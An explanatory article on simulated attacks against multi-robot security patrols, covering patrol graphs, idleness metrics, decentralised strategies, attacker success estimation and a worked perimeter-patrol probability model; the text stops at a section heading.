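# Simulated attacks on multi-robot patrols and what they show about designing for vulnerability

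## What is multi-robot patrol, and how can it be attacked?

In multi-robot patrol, a team of mobile robots keeps watch over a building, a perimeter or a larger area by repeatedly visiting its important places. Researchers have worked on it since the early 2000s, mostly as a problem of efficiency, studying how the robots should share the work so that no place goes long without a visit. Proposed uses include security, environmental monitoring and disaster recovery. In security, an attacker can watch the robots and act when they are elsewhere, or target the robots themselves. A smaller body of research therefore simulates attacks on patrols to find the weak points before anyone relies on the system. Much of the recent work on simulated attacks comes from the University of Bristol.

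### From floor plan to patrol graph

Designers of robot patrols usually first reduce the floor plan to a patrol graph, which consists of the points to visit (vertices) and the routes between them (edges). Each edge is weighted by its length or by the time a robot needs to travel it. Software can do part of this work. *Patrolling Simulator v6.0*, an early tool by Portugal and Rocha, extracts a skeleton of the open space from the map and uses it to compute the points and routes.

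Graphs of real buildings are sparse. "Cumberland", a map used throughout this literature, measures 52 by 37 metres and reduces to 40 points and 44 edges. Connecting 40 points takes at least 39 edges, so the map has only five independent loops. A robot that enters a dead end has to come back the same way, and anyone who sees it go in can estimate how long it will be away from the rest of the building.

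The standard measure of a patrol is idleness, the time since any robot last visited a point. If the last visit to point *v* happened at time *t*<sub>last</sub>, then its idleness at time *t* is

*I<sub>v</sub>*(*t*) = *t* − *t*<sub>last</sub>

and the next visit sets it back to zero. To describe a whole patrol, researchers take either the mean over all points and all moments or the maximum, which is the longest that any point ever waited. The two can come apart. Farinelli, Iocchi and Nardi, in *Distributed On-Line Dynamic Task Assignment for Multi-Robot Patrolling*, point out that a good average can go with a wide spread, where some points see robots very often and others much less, and that some surveillance applications could not accept this. An attacker would look for the neglected points.

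A single robot keeps the longest wait between visits as short as possible by repeating the shortest closed tour through all the points, which is the solution to the travelling-salesman problem. If the tour lasts *L* seconds, the robot returns to each point every *L* seconds, so a shorter tour means a shorter wait. No irregular route can do better, and Portugal and Rocha (2013), in *Distributed multi-robot patrol*, credit the proof to Chevaleyre. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that finds the exact optimum quickly on every large graph, but a standard heuristic (Lin–Kernighan) typically gets within 5% of it. In buildings, dead ends often rule out any tour that passes each point only once, and the robot then follows the shortest closed walk, retracing some corridors.

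### Central plans and decentralised strategies

A central planner can route several robots in two main ways. It can space them evenly along one shared tour, so that with four robots on a 240-second tour, one passes each point every 60 seconds. Or it can divide the graph into regions and give each robot its own tour. According to Portugal and Rocha (2015), in *Cooperative multi-robot patrol with Bayesian learning*, researchers generally favour the shared tour for small teams or balanced graphs, and regions for large teams or graphs with very uneven edges. For example, if a long corridor joins two wings, every robot on a shared tour spends time travelling along it, which the planner can avoid by assigning one robot to each wing.

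Planning of this kind can come with guarantees about how far the result falls short of the optimum, but they hold only while the team and the map stay as they were when the routes were planned. If a robot on a shared tour breaks down, it leaves a gap of twice the usual length that travels round the building. If a robot with its own region breaks down, the whole region goes unvisited until somebody notices. Santhirasegaram, Mogensen and van Peet, in *Distributed Multi-Robot Partition-based Patrolling with Fault Tolerance*, had to add scheduled meetings between neighbouring robots so that a missed meeting would reveal the loss. A changed map can also invalidate the plan, and even adding a robot means recalculating every route (Ward, Richards and Hunt, 2025, *Practical Handling of Dynamic Environments in Decentralised Multi-Robot Patrol*).

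In decentralised strategies, each robot decides where to go next instead of following a plan. It usually does this on arriving at a point, using its own observations and its teammates' messages. There is no central computer whose loss would stop the patrol. If a robot drops out, the points it would have visited go unvisited until the time since their last visit is long enough for another robot to choose them.

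Adaptive patrols can also be more efficient than fixed ones. In Portugal and Rocha's simulations of twelve robots on a poorly connected map, average idleness was 121 seconds under CBLS, a decentralised strategy that learns during the patrol, compared with 184 seconds with fixed regions and 265 with a fixed cyclic route. The exact margins deserve some caution because Portugal and Rocha designed CBLS and ran each setting only three times, but the fixed plans did have disadvantages in these tests. Their routes were approximate, and the simulated robots got in each other's way, which the theory of optimal tours leaves out.

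Decentralised patrols can still perform badly when the map changes. Ward and colleagues slowed routes to a tenth of their normal speed for long stretches while the robots kept using their original travel times. Mean idleness under three decentralised strategies rose to between 2.5 and 4.3 times its usual level. Some of that rise was unavoidable, since a blocked corridor delays robots even if they know about it. Kobayashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) describe another drawback of decentralisation in *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness*. They argue that operators struggle to predict teams that coordinate through local interactions, because operators usually can't see those interactions. They count this among the reasons such teams remain rare in practice.

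### How five strategies choose the next point

Most of the attack experiments use some selection from the same five decentralised strategies.

- DTAP works by auction. A robot picks the point that offers the best balance of high idleness and low travel cost, announces it with a bid, and goes there if no teammate replies with a lower bid. The bid is the number of points the robot is already responsible for, multiplied by the distance from the centre of those points to the new one, so busy or distant robots tend to lose and the team drifts into separate territories.
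- CBLS scores each neighbouring point by its average idleness, with some weight on what lies one step beyond, and multiplies this by a learned "strength" for the route leading there. After each move the robot strengthens the route to its least-visited neighbour and weakens the route to the most-visited one. It ignores points that a teammate has announced.
- SEBS computes a gain for each neighbouring point, its idleness divided by its distance, and converts the gain into a score that rises exponentially. The score then halves for every teammate that has announced an intention to go to the same point.
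- ER predicts how idle each point will be, using information that the robots share, and weighs this against the cost of getting there. Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Multi-robot patrol*, introduced it and use the same predictions to keep robots from converging on one point. Santhirasegaram and colleagues describe it as a relative of SEBS that depends less on parameters tied to team size.
- RAND is the baseline. The robot moves to a random neighbouring point, and in the version that the Bristol group uses it skips any point that a teammate has already announced.

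Of the five strategies, only RAND chooses at random. CBLS and SEBS compute probabilities, and the word "Bayesian" in their full names can mislead, but the robot always takes the option with the highest probability, so it makes the same choice whenever it has the same information. Portugal and Rocha present the approach as non-deterministic and much less predictable than a fixed tour, but any variation comes from events during the patrol, such as a robot having to steer around a teammate or a message arriving late.

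A decentralised patrol can still become very regular. When Portugal and Rocha ran SEBS on small physical robots on a four-by-four grid, one robot, and then a pair, tended to settle into optimal travelling-salesman tours after some initial exploration. They reported this as a success, and it is one for idleness, but it also means that someone who times the robots' visits can predict when they will return.

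### Two families of attack

The first family of attacks exploits the robots' movements without interfering with the robots themselves. The attacker tries to reach a location and finish a task there before a robot arrives. The usual example is planting an eavesdropping device in an office.

In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) define a successful attack using two quantities. The attack duration τ is how long the attacker must stay at the chosen point, and the time horizon *T* is the total time available for watching and attacking. The attacker chooses a point and a starting time *t*, with 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T* − τ so that there is time to finish. The attack succeeds if no robot visits that point between *t* and *t* + τ. In their tests, the attacker had one attempt, τ ranged from 30 to 180 seconds, and *T* ranged from five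 minutes to an hour.

Suppose a robot passes a door exactly every 120 seconds. An attacker who needs 30 seconds can start at any time in the first 90 seconds after a visit, so starting at random works three times in four, and starting just after the robot leaves always works. An attacker who needs 180 seconds can never succeed at that door. More generally, a patrol whose maximum idleness stays below τ is safe from this kind of attack, whatever the attacker knows. Few teams can manage that on a large map with a short τ, and the interesting cases are those with gaps that the attacker has to find.

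The set-up helps the attacker in some respects, because it assumes that the attacker can always see every robot's position and every point's idleness, and can appear at any point without being detected beforehand. Ward and colleagues justify the undetected entry by suggesting that the attacker could be a trusted insider, whose presence in the building raises no concern until the attack begins. The set-up also simplifies detection. A robot that visits the point under attack always catches the attacker, which helps the patrol, but a robot that only passes within sight of the point never does, which helps the attacker.

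In the second family of attacks, the attacker interferes with the team itself by disabling robots, cutting their communications or feeding them false messages. This could work because of how the strategies choose where robots go next.

Disabling a robot lengthens the gaps between visits, and the harm can be greater if its teammates keep deferring to it. DTAP's designers recognized that even an ordinary breakdown could cause this problem. If the robot with the best bid for a point failed, the others might never go there. A robot choosing a point therefore treats its own bid as the best unless a working teammate sends a lower one, and it stops waiting for replies after a set time.

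Cutting communications leaves each robot with stale estimates of idleness and no knowledge of where the others are heading. A comparison by Portugal and Rocha gives a rough measure of how much knowing the others' intentions helps. They tested SEBS against an otherwise similar strategy in which robots report their arrivals but do not take account of each other's intentions. SEBS achieved average idleness up to 22% lower with teams of twelve, but the two performed about the same with a single robot, which has no teammates' intentions to consider.

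False messages are potentially the most awkward of the three for a decentralised team, because the robots depend on each other's reports. In DTAP, a robot that hears from a teammate compares their two estimates of each point's idleness and keeps the lower one. This works when reports are true, since the lower estimate normally reflects a more recent visit. But a false report of a visit would override correct information and make the point look less urgent than it is. This is an inference from the rule, not an experimental result, because Farinelli and colleagues explicitly set attackers aside. Researchers who study such cases use the term "Byzantine robot", borrowed from distributed computing, for a team member that has failed or been taken over and may send any message.

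Errors can spread through a patrol even when no robot lies. In *Collective Anomaly Perception During Multi-Robot Patrol*, Madin, Lawry and Hunt (2023) had eight simulated robots look for one planted anomaly using sensors that were sometimes wrong. Whenever two robots came within five metres of each other, they exchanged beliefs. Strategies that mixed the robots more tended to reach a correct consensus faster. But at a 5% error rate, the worst of the ten strategies produced about six false alarms per run, compared with well under one for the best. A deliberate falsehood would presumably spread through the same exchanges.

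The two families of attack can combine, since removing a robot widens the gaps that a second attacker can slip through. Researchers mostly study them separately. Ward and colleagues, for instance, test only attacks on the patrol's movements and leave out the robots' cybersecurity, though they call it essential to the safety of such systems in the real world.

### Red-teaming a patrol in simulation

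In security, red-teaming means staging an attack on one's own system to evaluate it. Human experts normally carry out the attack. At a physical site this is expensive and complicated, and each exercise evaluates one site on one occasion.

Ward and colleagues give two reasons why robot patrols are a natural target for simulated red-teaming. A robot's policy may be predictable, and a simulated attacker can find that sort of weakness. Autonomous robots are also easier to simulate than systems built around people, so the "reality gap", the difference between behaviour in simulation and in the world, should be smaller and the conclusions should transfer better.

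This argument is convincing for robot guards, because a patrol strategy is a program and a simulator can run the same program as the robots. Modeling a human guard's habits would involve a good deal of guesswork. The argument is weaker for intruders, who may well be people. A simulated attacker with a perfect view of every robot is better treated as a demanding test of the patrol than as a realistic model of a burglar.

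The main tool for this work is ROS Patrolling Sim, an open simulator named after the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used body of robot software. It simulates wheeled robots with laser rangefinders and odometry, which estimates position from wheel rotation and drifts as errors accumulate. Much like physical robots, they have to locate themselves on the map, plan paths and avoid one another. Farinelli and colleagues added a 0.2-second delay to each message to match what they had seen on a real wireless network. They also argued for keeping problems such as localisation errors and robots blocking each other in the simulation, because these affect real patrols and a more abstract simulator would hide them.

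Figures from different papers are not always comparable, even when the papers use the same simulator. Portugal and Rocha ran their robots at up to 0.2 metres per second, while Farinelli and colleagues ran theirs at up to 1.0, and speed greatly affects idleness. Speed would also affect an attacker's chances, because τ is a fixed number of seconds and slower robots leave longer gaps between visits.

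More realistic simulations take more computing time, which matters because the attack experiments are large. According to the *patrolling_sim* listing on ROS Index, the standard navigation modules may limit how many robots one machine can simulate. Ward and colleagues recorded 50 hour-long patrols for every combination of four strategies, three maps and five team sizes, for a total of 3,000 hours. They then played the recordings to each simulated attacker, one timestep at a time. They could reuse the recordings because their attackers do nothing to the robots before striking. Attacks that disable or deceive robots change how the team moves from then on, so each one needs a fresh simulation.

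MAGESim, which the Bristol group used for its work on changing environments, gives up some realism for speed. It models the patrol as robots moving along the edges of a graph at speeds the experimenter can vary, without simulating wheels or laser scans. This made it practical for Ward and colleagues to simulate teams of up to 16 robots, and to run a 24-hour patrol of a graph with travel times from Bristol's road traffic. Patil, Malegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *GAMMS*, have since built another graph-based simulator, for contests between teams of agents, that makes a similar trade-off. A graph-level simulation is likely to miss the interference between robots that Farinelli and colleagues wanted to keep, such as two robots meeting in a narrow corridor and both arriving late. Such a delay could determine whether an attacker who needs only 30 seconds succeeds.

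## How is a patrol's performance under attack measured?

Researchers judge a patrol either by how long its points go between robot visits or by how often simulated attackers get past it. The time between visits was the earlier measure, and it can be calculated without simulating an attacker. Designers usually tune their strategies for regular visits. Ward and Hunt (2023) pointed out in *An Empirical Method for Benchmarking Multi-Robot Patrol Strategies in Adversarial Environments* that few people had analysed those strategies against potential attackers. They ran simulated attackers against the patrols and estimated the probability that an attack succeeds.

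### Averaging the wait

Suppose a simulator logs the idleness of all *n* points once a second for *D* seconds. Mean idleness is the average of all those readings:

mean idleness = (1 / *nD*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *I<sub>v</sub>*(*t*)

Mean-maximum idleness keeps only the longest-waiting point in each second, then averages over time:

mean-maximum idleness = (1 / *D*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> max<sub>*v*</sub> *I<sub>v</sub>*(*t*)

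A stricter measure is the longest wait anywhere during the patrol. Chevaleyre, in *Theoretical Analysis of the Multi-agent Patrolling Problem*, calls this worst idleness and uses it mainly because it is easier to analyse than the average. It is harder to measure because a longer simulation might have found a longer wait, so the measured value can be too low but never too high.

Average idleness understates neglect by different amounts for different strategies. In *On the Performance and Scalability of Multi-Robot Patrolling Algorithms* (2011), Portugal and Rocha compared five strategies and found that the idleness of the most neglected point was typically about 2.7 times the average for the graph. The ratio was about 2.25 when each robot simply went to the neighbouring point with the highest idleness. It was about 3.25 when the robots also took distance into account, which tended to keep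 them among points that were close together. The ratio also grew with team size, so for the same average idleness, the most neglected point can go unvisited for longer with twelve robots than with two.

### Success rates and a worked example

The attacker success probability is the share of simulated scenarios in which the attacker finishes before a robot arrives. If the attacker succeeds in *k* of *N* scenarios, the estimate is

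*p*<sub>attack</sub> = *k* / *N*

and the patrol's own success probability is *p*(*s*) = 1 − *p*<sub>attack</sub>. In the 2025 experiments by Ward and colleagues, an attacker who never launches an attack counts as having failed, so those scenarios go down as successes for the patrol. For robots guarding a perimeter, Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2011), in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, work with the probability of penetration detection (ppd), the chance that a robot passes a segment while an attack there is under way.

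A small example shows how idleness can fail to predict attack success. Four points lie on a ring, 30 seconds apart, and two robots circle it in the same direction on opposite sides. A lap takes 120 seconds, so a robot reaches each point every 60 seconds. Idleness at a point rises steadily from 0 to 60 seconds and then resets to 0, so its mean is 30 seconds.

If a robot visits a location every 60 seconds, an attack that takes 45 seconds succeeds only if it starts in the first 15 seconds after a visit. An attacker who starts at a random moment therefore succeeds 25% of the time, while one who starts just after a robot leaves always succeeds, even though the patrol and its idleness are the same in both cases.

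Now suppose one robot follows 30 seconds behind the other. The gaps at each point alternate between 30 and 90 seconds.

| | Robots on opposite sides | One robot 30 seconds behind the other |
|---|---|---|
| Mean idleness | 30 s | 37.5 s |
| Mean-maximum idleness | 45 s | 75 s |
| Average gap between visits | 60 s | 60 s |
| 45-second attack, random start | 25% | 37.5% |
| 45-second attack, started just after either robot leaves | 100% | 50% |

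The evenly spaced robots do better by either measure of idleness, and also against an attacker who starts at random. But the bunched pair does better against an attacker who strikes as soon as any robot leaves, because half the time the other robot turns up 30 seconds later.

Bunching is still not a good defence, because an attacker who watches for a lap will see the pattern, wait for the second robot to go by and succeed every time. If the attack takes 75 seconds, the evenly spaced patrol is safe, while the bunched one still leaves a 90-second opening. Ranking patrols by security requires an attack duration and an assumption about what the attacker knows, and mean idleness includes neither. This is also why game theorists ask about exploitability, which is how much an opponent tailored to the patrol could gain.

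The random-start figures follow a general rule. If the gaps at a point are *g*<sub>1</sub>, *g*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the chance of success there is

*p*<sub>random</sub> = Σ max(0, *g<sub>i</sub>* − τ) / Σ *g<sub>i</sub>*

Gaps shorter than τ add nothing to the numerator, so shortening them further does little for security unless it frees a robot to close a longer gap elsewhere.

Some researchers try to measure predictability directly. *On Patrolling Security Games, Modeling Agents, and Computing Viable Strategies* (Diaz Alvarenga, 2024) describes metrics based on the entropy of return times, which is higher when the time until the next visit is harder to guess. Entropy can also mislead, as the two example patrols show. The evenly spaced robots score zero bits because the gap is always 60 seconds. The bunched robots score one bit if the calculation only counts how often each gap occurs,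 even though anyone who notices the alternation can predict every visit.

### The averaging trap

The two ring patrols tie in one row of the table. Both visit every point twice per lap, so the average gap between visits is 60 seconds in each. Some patrol research has reported this quantity, or something very close to it, as average idleness. It comes from measuring a point's idleness only when a robot arrives, when it equals the gap that has just ended.

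Ward, McConville and Hunt (2024), in *Lightweight Decentralized Neural Network-Based Strategies for Multi-Robot Patrolling*, explain why recording a point's idleness only when a robot visits is misleading. A long gap between visits counts once, just like a short one, although the point spends far more time in it. If the robots never return to a point, its last and longest gap may not count at all. The paper's solution is to log the idleness of every point every second.

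The two averages can differ widely. In an hour-long run, a robot might visit a storeroom every 30 seconds for ten minutes, after which no robot ever returns. The storeroom's average idleness is 30 seconds if measured at each visit, but about 21 minutes if measured at every second of the hour. Even if a robot came back in the final second, the average over visits would rise only to about 171 seconds.

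For completed gaps with average length *ḡ* and standard deviation *s*, the two averages are related by

mean idleness over time = *ḡ*/2 + *s*²/(2*ḡ*)

The average over visits is just *ḡ*. It leaves out the term containing *s*², so it does not penalise irregular visits.

Both definitions appear in the literature. In 2011, Portugal and Rocha defined a point's average idleness over time, but in their 2013 paper on SEBS they used a formula that gives each gap equal weight. The code of ROS Patrolling Sim, by Portugal and Iocchi, also updates a point's average only when a robot reaches it. At each arrival, the program finds which point has waited longest and prints the result, but doesn't add it to the averages. Ward (2026), in *On the Design, Analysis, and Evaluation of Online Strategies*, calls the comparisons of patrol strategies in the literature inconsistent, and different definitions of average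 idleness are one way they can be.

The choice of averaging formula seems to have mattered most for CBLS. Portugal and Rocha's 2016 paper presenting CBLS uses the equal-weight formula and reports better results for it than for several leading strategies. When Ward and colleagues logged every point each second, CBLS did badly. Its relative mean idleness was 4.10, compared with 1.07 for MNS, their own decentralised strategy, which scores points with three artificial neurons. Relative mean-maximum idleness was 6.60 for CBLS and 1.28 for MNS. These scores are ratios, which puts maps of different sizes on one scale, and 1 is ideal. Ward and colleagues attribute the contrast with CBLS's earlier reputation to the averaging.

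They were testing their own strategy, as Portugal and Rocha were with CBLS, so the exact margin calls for some caution. But a nearly fourfold difference would be hard to explain by tuning alone. It also casts doubt on CBLS's wide lead over fixed plans in Portugal and Rocha's simulations. A fixed route tends to produce regular gaps, so switching to an average over time would probably help it more than CBLS and narrow the lead.

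Averaging may also be part of why CBLS neglects points. Its robots choose where to go partly by each point's average idleness. If they compute that with the equal-weight formula, ten minutes of neglect adds only about six seconds to the average for a point with 99 earlier visits. This is an inference from the published rule, and nobody seems to have tested it separately.

### How many runs are enough?

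Idleness can be measured every second, but each simulated attack produces only one success or failure, so measuring success rates takes many more runs. Portugal and Rocha ran each of their 2011 trials only three times and considered that sufficient because the standard deviation between repeats averaged 4.42%. They stopped each simulation once average idleness had settled to within 2.5%. That is reasonable for measuring an average, but some of the rare long gaps between visits may not have appeared by then.

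Ward and colleagues made 50 simulated recordings for each combination of strategy, map and team size, and added 25 recordings of a physical team. They cut the recordings from longer runs, partly to vary the starting positions. This also let them skip the start of each patrol, when idleness is misleadingly low because the simulator treats every point as if a robot had just visited it.

If an attacker succeeds in 15 of 25 recordings, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 41% to 77%, using Wilson's method. With 30 successes in 50 recordings, it runs from about 46% to 72%. The method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Both intervals include 50%, so even 50 recordings are too few to show whether this attacker usually wins or usually loses. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four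 times as many runs, and estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes nearly 400.

A perfect record leaves less doubt but doesn't remove it. If a patrol stops all 25 attacks, the attacker's true success probability could still be as high as 13%. If it stops all 50 attacks, the probability could still be as high as 7%, which might be too high for a site where a single intrusion would be a disaster.

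Comparing two patrols is harder than measuring one because both estimates are uncertain. With 50 independent recordings of each patrol and success rates near 50%, the rates have to differ by around 20 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing two attackers is easier if both face the same recordings, as they did in the 2025 experiments. An easy recording is then easy for both, and only the recordings on which their results differ help show which attacker is better.

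All of this assumes that the recordings are independent. Two stretches of the same long patrol may resemble each other more than two separate patrols would, in which case 50 recordings provide less information than 50 independent ones. The problem is more extreme when idleness is logged every second. In their 2024 comparison, Ward and colleagues ran each scenario five times, for six hours each time. Each run produced 21,600 readings per point, but a reading barely differs from the one a second earlier, so the variation between the five runs is a better guide to the uncertainty.

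### Comparing patrols across maps and teams

A raw success rate depends heavily on the scenario. One robot in a large building will lose to most attackers whatever its strategy, and a strategy that researchers tested mainly on small teams would look poor for that reason alone. One correction is to compare each strategy with the best one in the same scenario:

difference from best = *p*<sub>best</sub>(*s*) − *p*(*s*)

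where *p*<sub>best</sub>(*s*) is the highest patrol success probability that any of the tested strategies achieved. The best strategy scores zero. This removes much of the effect of the scenario's difficulty, but it also removes the level of security. If the best strategy stops 10% of attacks and another stops 8%, the difference is only two percentage points and neither is much use. The score can also change without any change in the patrol, because adding a stronger strategy to the comparison makes all the others look worse.

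For interference such as lost messages, the usual measure is relative degradation:

relative degradation = idleness with interference / idleness without it

A value of 1 means no effect. The multiples by which slowed routes raised idleness are ratios of this kind. A designer needs both the ratio and the idleness itself, because a strategy with a lower ratio can still have higher idleness. If interference raises one strategy's idleness from 20 to 40 seconds and another's from 60 to 90, the first has a ratio of 2 and the second 1.5, but the first still has less than half the idleness of the second while the interference lasts.

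Researchers then usually average over scenarios to get one figure per strategy. Each of Ward and colleagues' tables shows how success rates change with one variable, averaged over all the others. An attacker who chose the place and time at random succeeded 82% of the time against a single robot, 53% against teams of four and 25% against teams of twelve. The average across all five team sizes is also 53%, which matches the result for four robots but is far too high for a site with twelve and far too low for a site with one.

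Averages can also hide changes in how strategies rank. In the 2011 tests by Portugal and Rocha, a strategy in which each robot planned over the whole map did well mostly in small teams and fell behind in larger ones, where the robots kept running into each other. Dividing the map into regions generally worked best for larger teams and was rarely worth the effort for small ones. A designer who looked only at averages over team sizes would choose the same strategy for every site. The map also affected performance, as all five strategies had lower idleness on a map of 1,542 square metres than on one of 1,357. Portugal and Rocha attribute this to the larger map's better connections, though it also had only 32 points to visit, compared with 66 on the smaller one.

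Pooling makes the estimates look more precise. In the 2025 experiments, each strategy has 750 recordings across three maps and five team sizes, which would put a pooled success rate within about four percentage points of the true average for those maps and teams. Replaying the recordings with three time horizons and three attack durations gives 6,750 results per attacker, but these all come from the same 750 recordings. For someone with a different building, the small number of maps matters most.

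### What the measures leave out

Most of these measures treat every point as equally important. In both the 2024 and the 2025 experiments, a successful attack on a broom cupboard would count as much as one on a server room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this and say their attacker would be simple to adapt, but that the right values depend on the site. One option is to multiply each point's idleness by its importance, which gives weighted idleness. Diaz Alvarenga uses the protection ratio, which weights attacks by the value of their targets:

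protection ratio = value of the targets in stopped attacks / value of the targets in all attempted attacks

Suppose a server room is worth 10 and nine storerooms are worth 1 each, and an attacker strikes each of them once. A patrol that stops every attack except the one on the server room has stopped 90% of attacks, but its protection ratio is 9/19, or 47%. Diaz Alvarenga also gives each target its own attack time, because a long gap between visits may be harmless at a door that takes ten minutes to force but dangerous at one that takes thirty seconds.

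The cost of getting caught is missing from both approaches. In Diaz Alvarenga's model, an attacker who succeeds gains the value of the target and one who is caught gets zero. For Ward and colleagues, a failed attack and no attack at all are equivalent. Under either rule, an attacker who is running out of time has no reason to hold back from even a very poor gamble. A real intruder might face arrest. If success is worth *v* and capture costs *c*, an attack has a positive expected value only when

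*p*<sub>attack</sub> > *c* / (*v* + *c*)

If being captured loses an attacker as much as succeeding would gain, an attack is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds 50%. On the ring with evenly spaced robots, that would deter the attacker who strikes at random and succeeds 25% of the time, but not the one who waits for a robot to leave. Including the loss from capture would therefore probably reduce the number of attacks and raise the success rate of those that remain. A designer would need both figures, because the success rate alone would make a patrol that deters most attackers look worse.

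The attack experiments also leave out false alarms, since the simulated robots never report an attack that isn't there. Real sensors sometimes do, and more visits create more chances for error. If robots visit each of Cumberland's 40 points every two minutes, they make 1,200 visits an hour. At one false alarm per thousand visits, guards would be called out for nothing slightly more than once an hour. Halving the time between visits would improve every measure of idleness but double the number of false alarms. Guards who get used to false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one, and a success rate that counts an attack as stopped when a robot arrives would not reflect that delay.

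## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who knows the patrol algorithm?

The designer of a patrol can rarely be sure how much an attacker knows, but can plan for a full-knowledge attacker, who knows the patrol algorithm and the current position of every robot. A patrol catches any less informed attacker at least as often as it catches this one, so its probability of catching the full-knowledge attacker is a guaranteed minimum. Researchers have calculated this minimum exactly for robots circling a perimeter. Calculating it for a team inside a building is much harder.

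Agmon and colleagues begin with a closed fence 100 metres long, which four robots patrol at 1 metre per second. If the robots keep an even spacing and all drive the same way, one passes each point every 25 seconds, which is the shortest interval four robots can maintain along the whole fence. An attacker needs 20 seconds to get through, so, as on the ring of four points, someone who knows the algorithm can start right behind a robot and succeed every time.

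The robots can't come round any sooner, but Agmon and colleagues make them harder to predict by having them turn round at random from time to time. The attacker still knows the rule and where every robot is, but not which way the robots will go next, so right behind a robot is no longer a safe place to attack.

### The perimeter model

The model divides the perimeter into segments that each take a robot one time step to cross, so segments are shorter where rough ground or a corner slows the robot. At every step the robots go straight on with probability *p* and otherwise turn round. A robot stays in its segment while turning, which takes one step in the basic version. The value of *p* stays the same whatever the robots did before. An attack takes τ steps in a single segment, and a robot that enters the segment during those steps always detects it.

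Each segment has its own ppd, which depends on *p* and on where the segment lies relative to the robots. The attacker picks the segment with the lowest ppd, so the designer looks for the *p* that makes the lowest ppd as high as possible:

*p*<sub>opt</sub> = arg max<sub>*p*</sub> min<sub>*i*</sub> ppd<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*)

Random turning is useful only for a certain range of attack durations. If *d* empty segments lie between each robot and the next, the range is

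(*d* + turning time) / 2 ≤ τ < *d*

Random turns can help only when the attack's duration falls within a certain range, which is about 13 to 25 seconds for the 100-metre fence with a turning time of one second. If the attack is shorter, there is some segment that neither of the two nearest robots can reach in time, whatever they do, and an attacker who knows the algorithm always succeeds there. If the attack is longer, robots that never turn reach every segment in time, so no randomness is needed.

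The same limits give a rough idea of how many robots a site needs. Against a 15-second attack on this fence, seven robots driving steadily around it would stop every attempt. Four to six could stop some attempts if they turned at random. With three, an attacker with full knowledge could always get through.

Agmon and colleagues calculate the ppds with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. In this model, the robots are fixed and the segment under attack moves relative to them. Each empty segment has two states, one for each direction the robots may be facing. With probability *p*, the segment moves one place towards the robot approaching it. With probability 1 − *p*, it stays where it is and the robots turn around. There is also a "visited" state, which the chain never leaves, so only the first visit counts.

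That makes 2*d* + 1 states, and the probabilities of moving between them form a matrix *M*. Raising *M* to the power τ gives the probabilities after τ steps, including the probability that a robot has visited the segment. Since *p* is an unknown in the matrix, each ppd is a polynomial in *p*. The designer then needs the highest point of the lowest curve. This is always either the top of one curve or a point where two curves cross, so the algorithm only has to check those points. The computing time grows with about the fourth power of the distance between robots, which is manageable for ordinary perimeters.

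### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose the designer cuts the 100-metre fence into 5-metre segments, though real calculations would use much shorter ones. Each of the four robots then has four empty segments between it and the next. An attack takes 15 seconds, or three steps, and turning takes one step. Segment 1 is directly in front of one robot, and segment 4 is directly behind the next.

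- The robot behind segment 1 enters it on the first step with probability *p*. If it turns instead, it can still get there by turning back and driving forward on the third step, which adds *p*(1 − *p*)².
- Segment 2 needs two straight steps, with probability *p*². A robot that turns has no time left to reach it.
- Either robot can reach segment 3. The one behind it needs three straight steps, with probability *p*³, and the one ahead has to turn and drive back two segments, with probability (1 − *p*)*p*². The sum is *p*².
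- Only the robot that has just left segment 4 can reach it in time, by turning and driving back, with probability *p*(1 − *p*).

| | ppd | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.75 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)² | 100% | 80% | 62.5% |
| Segment 2 | *p*² | 100% | 56% | 25% |
| Segment 3 | *p*² | 100% | 56% | 25% |
| Segment 4 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0% | 19% | 25% |
| Average | | 75% | 53% | 34% |

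When *p* is 1, the robots never turn and never catch an attacker in segment 4. Lowering *p* from 1 raises the chance of catching an attacker in segment 4 but reduces it in segments 2 and 3. The curves *p*² and *p*(1 − *p*) cross at *p* = 1/2, where both equal 1/4. Below that value, *p*² is the lowest curve and falls as *p* falls. The best choice is therefore *p* = 1/2, which catches an attacker in the worst segment a quarter of the time.

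A guaranteed 25% chance of catching the attacker is much better than no guarantee, but the attacker still gets through three times in four. In expected value, attacking is worthwhile unless the attacker would lose more than three times as much from capture as they would gain from success.

The best possible guarantee depends mainly on how τ compares with the distance between robots. With τ fixed at eight steps, Agmon and colleagues found a best guarantee of 42% for *d* = 9, but only 5% for *d* = 15. Robots usually need to turn less often than in the small example. With *d* = 16, the best *p* was above 0.8 for every attack duration in the range.

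Better sensors help with short attacks. If a robot can see *L* segments ahead, both ends of the useful range fall by roughly *L* steps. An open fence is harder to guard than a closed one because the robots have to drive back and forth. Four robots that each cover 25 metres of an open 100-metre fence can leave an end point unvisited for 48 seconds. An attacker who needs 40 seconds could beat a steady patrol there, but could not beat one on the closed fence. The best *p* on an open fence also changes with the robot's position, so the designer has to calculate a set of values.

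### Why the robots keep their distance and turn together

A robot can't reach a distant segment without passing through the nearer ones, so its chance of arriving in time falls with distance. The perimeter's length is fixed, so moving two robots closer together widens a gap elsewhere, and a full-knowledge attacker would choose that gap. The lowest ppd is therefore highest when all the gaps are equal.

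To stay evenly spaced, all the robots have to turn at the same moment. If each robot decided for itself, two neighbours would sometimes drive apart, and the gap between them would grow by two segments with every step. Agmon and colleagues show that even spacing and turning together remain the best arrangement when sensors sometimes miss an attacker.

These conditions require close coordination, through a central controller or reliable communication. Agmon and colleagues also suggest giving every robot the same starting value for its random number generator, so that all of them produce the same sequence of turns without exchanging messages. But an attacker who obtained the starting value could predict every turn, as with a deterministic patrol.

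The proof does not cover decentralised teams without reliable communication, a case Agmon and colleagues leave for future work. DTAP, CBLS, SEBS, ER and RAND don't keep robots evenly spaced or make them turn in unison, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of them.

### Robots with a heading do better

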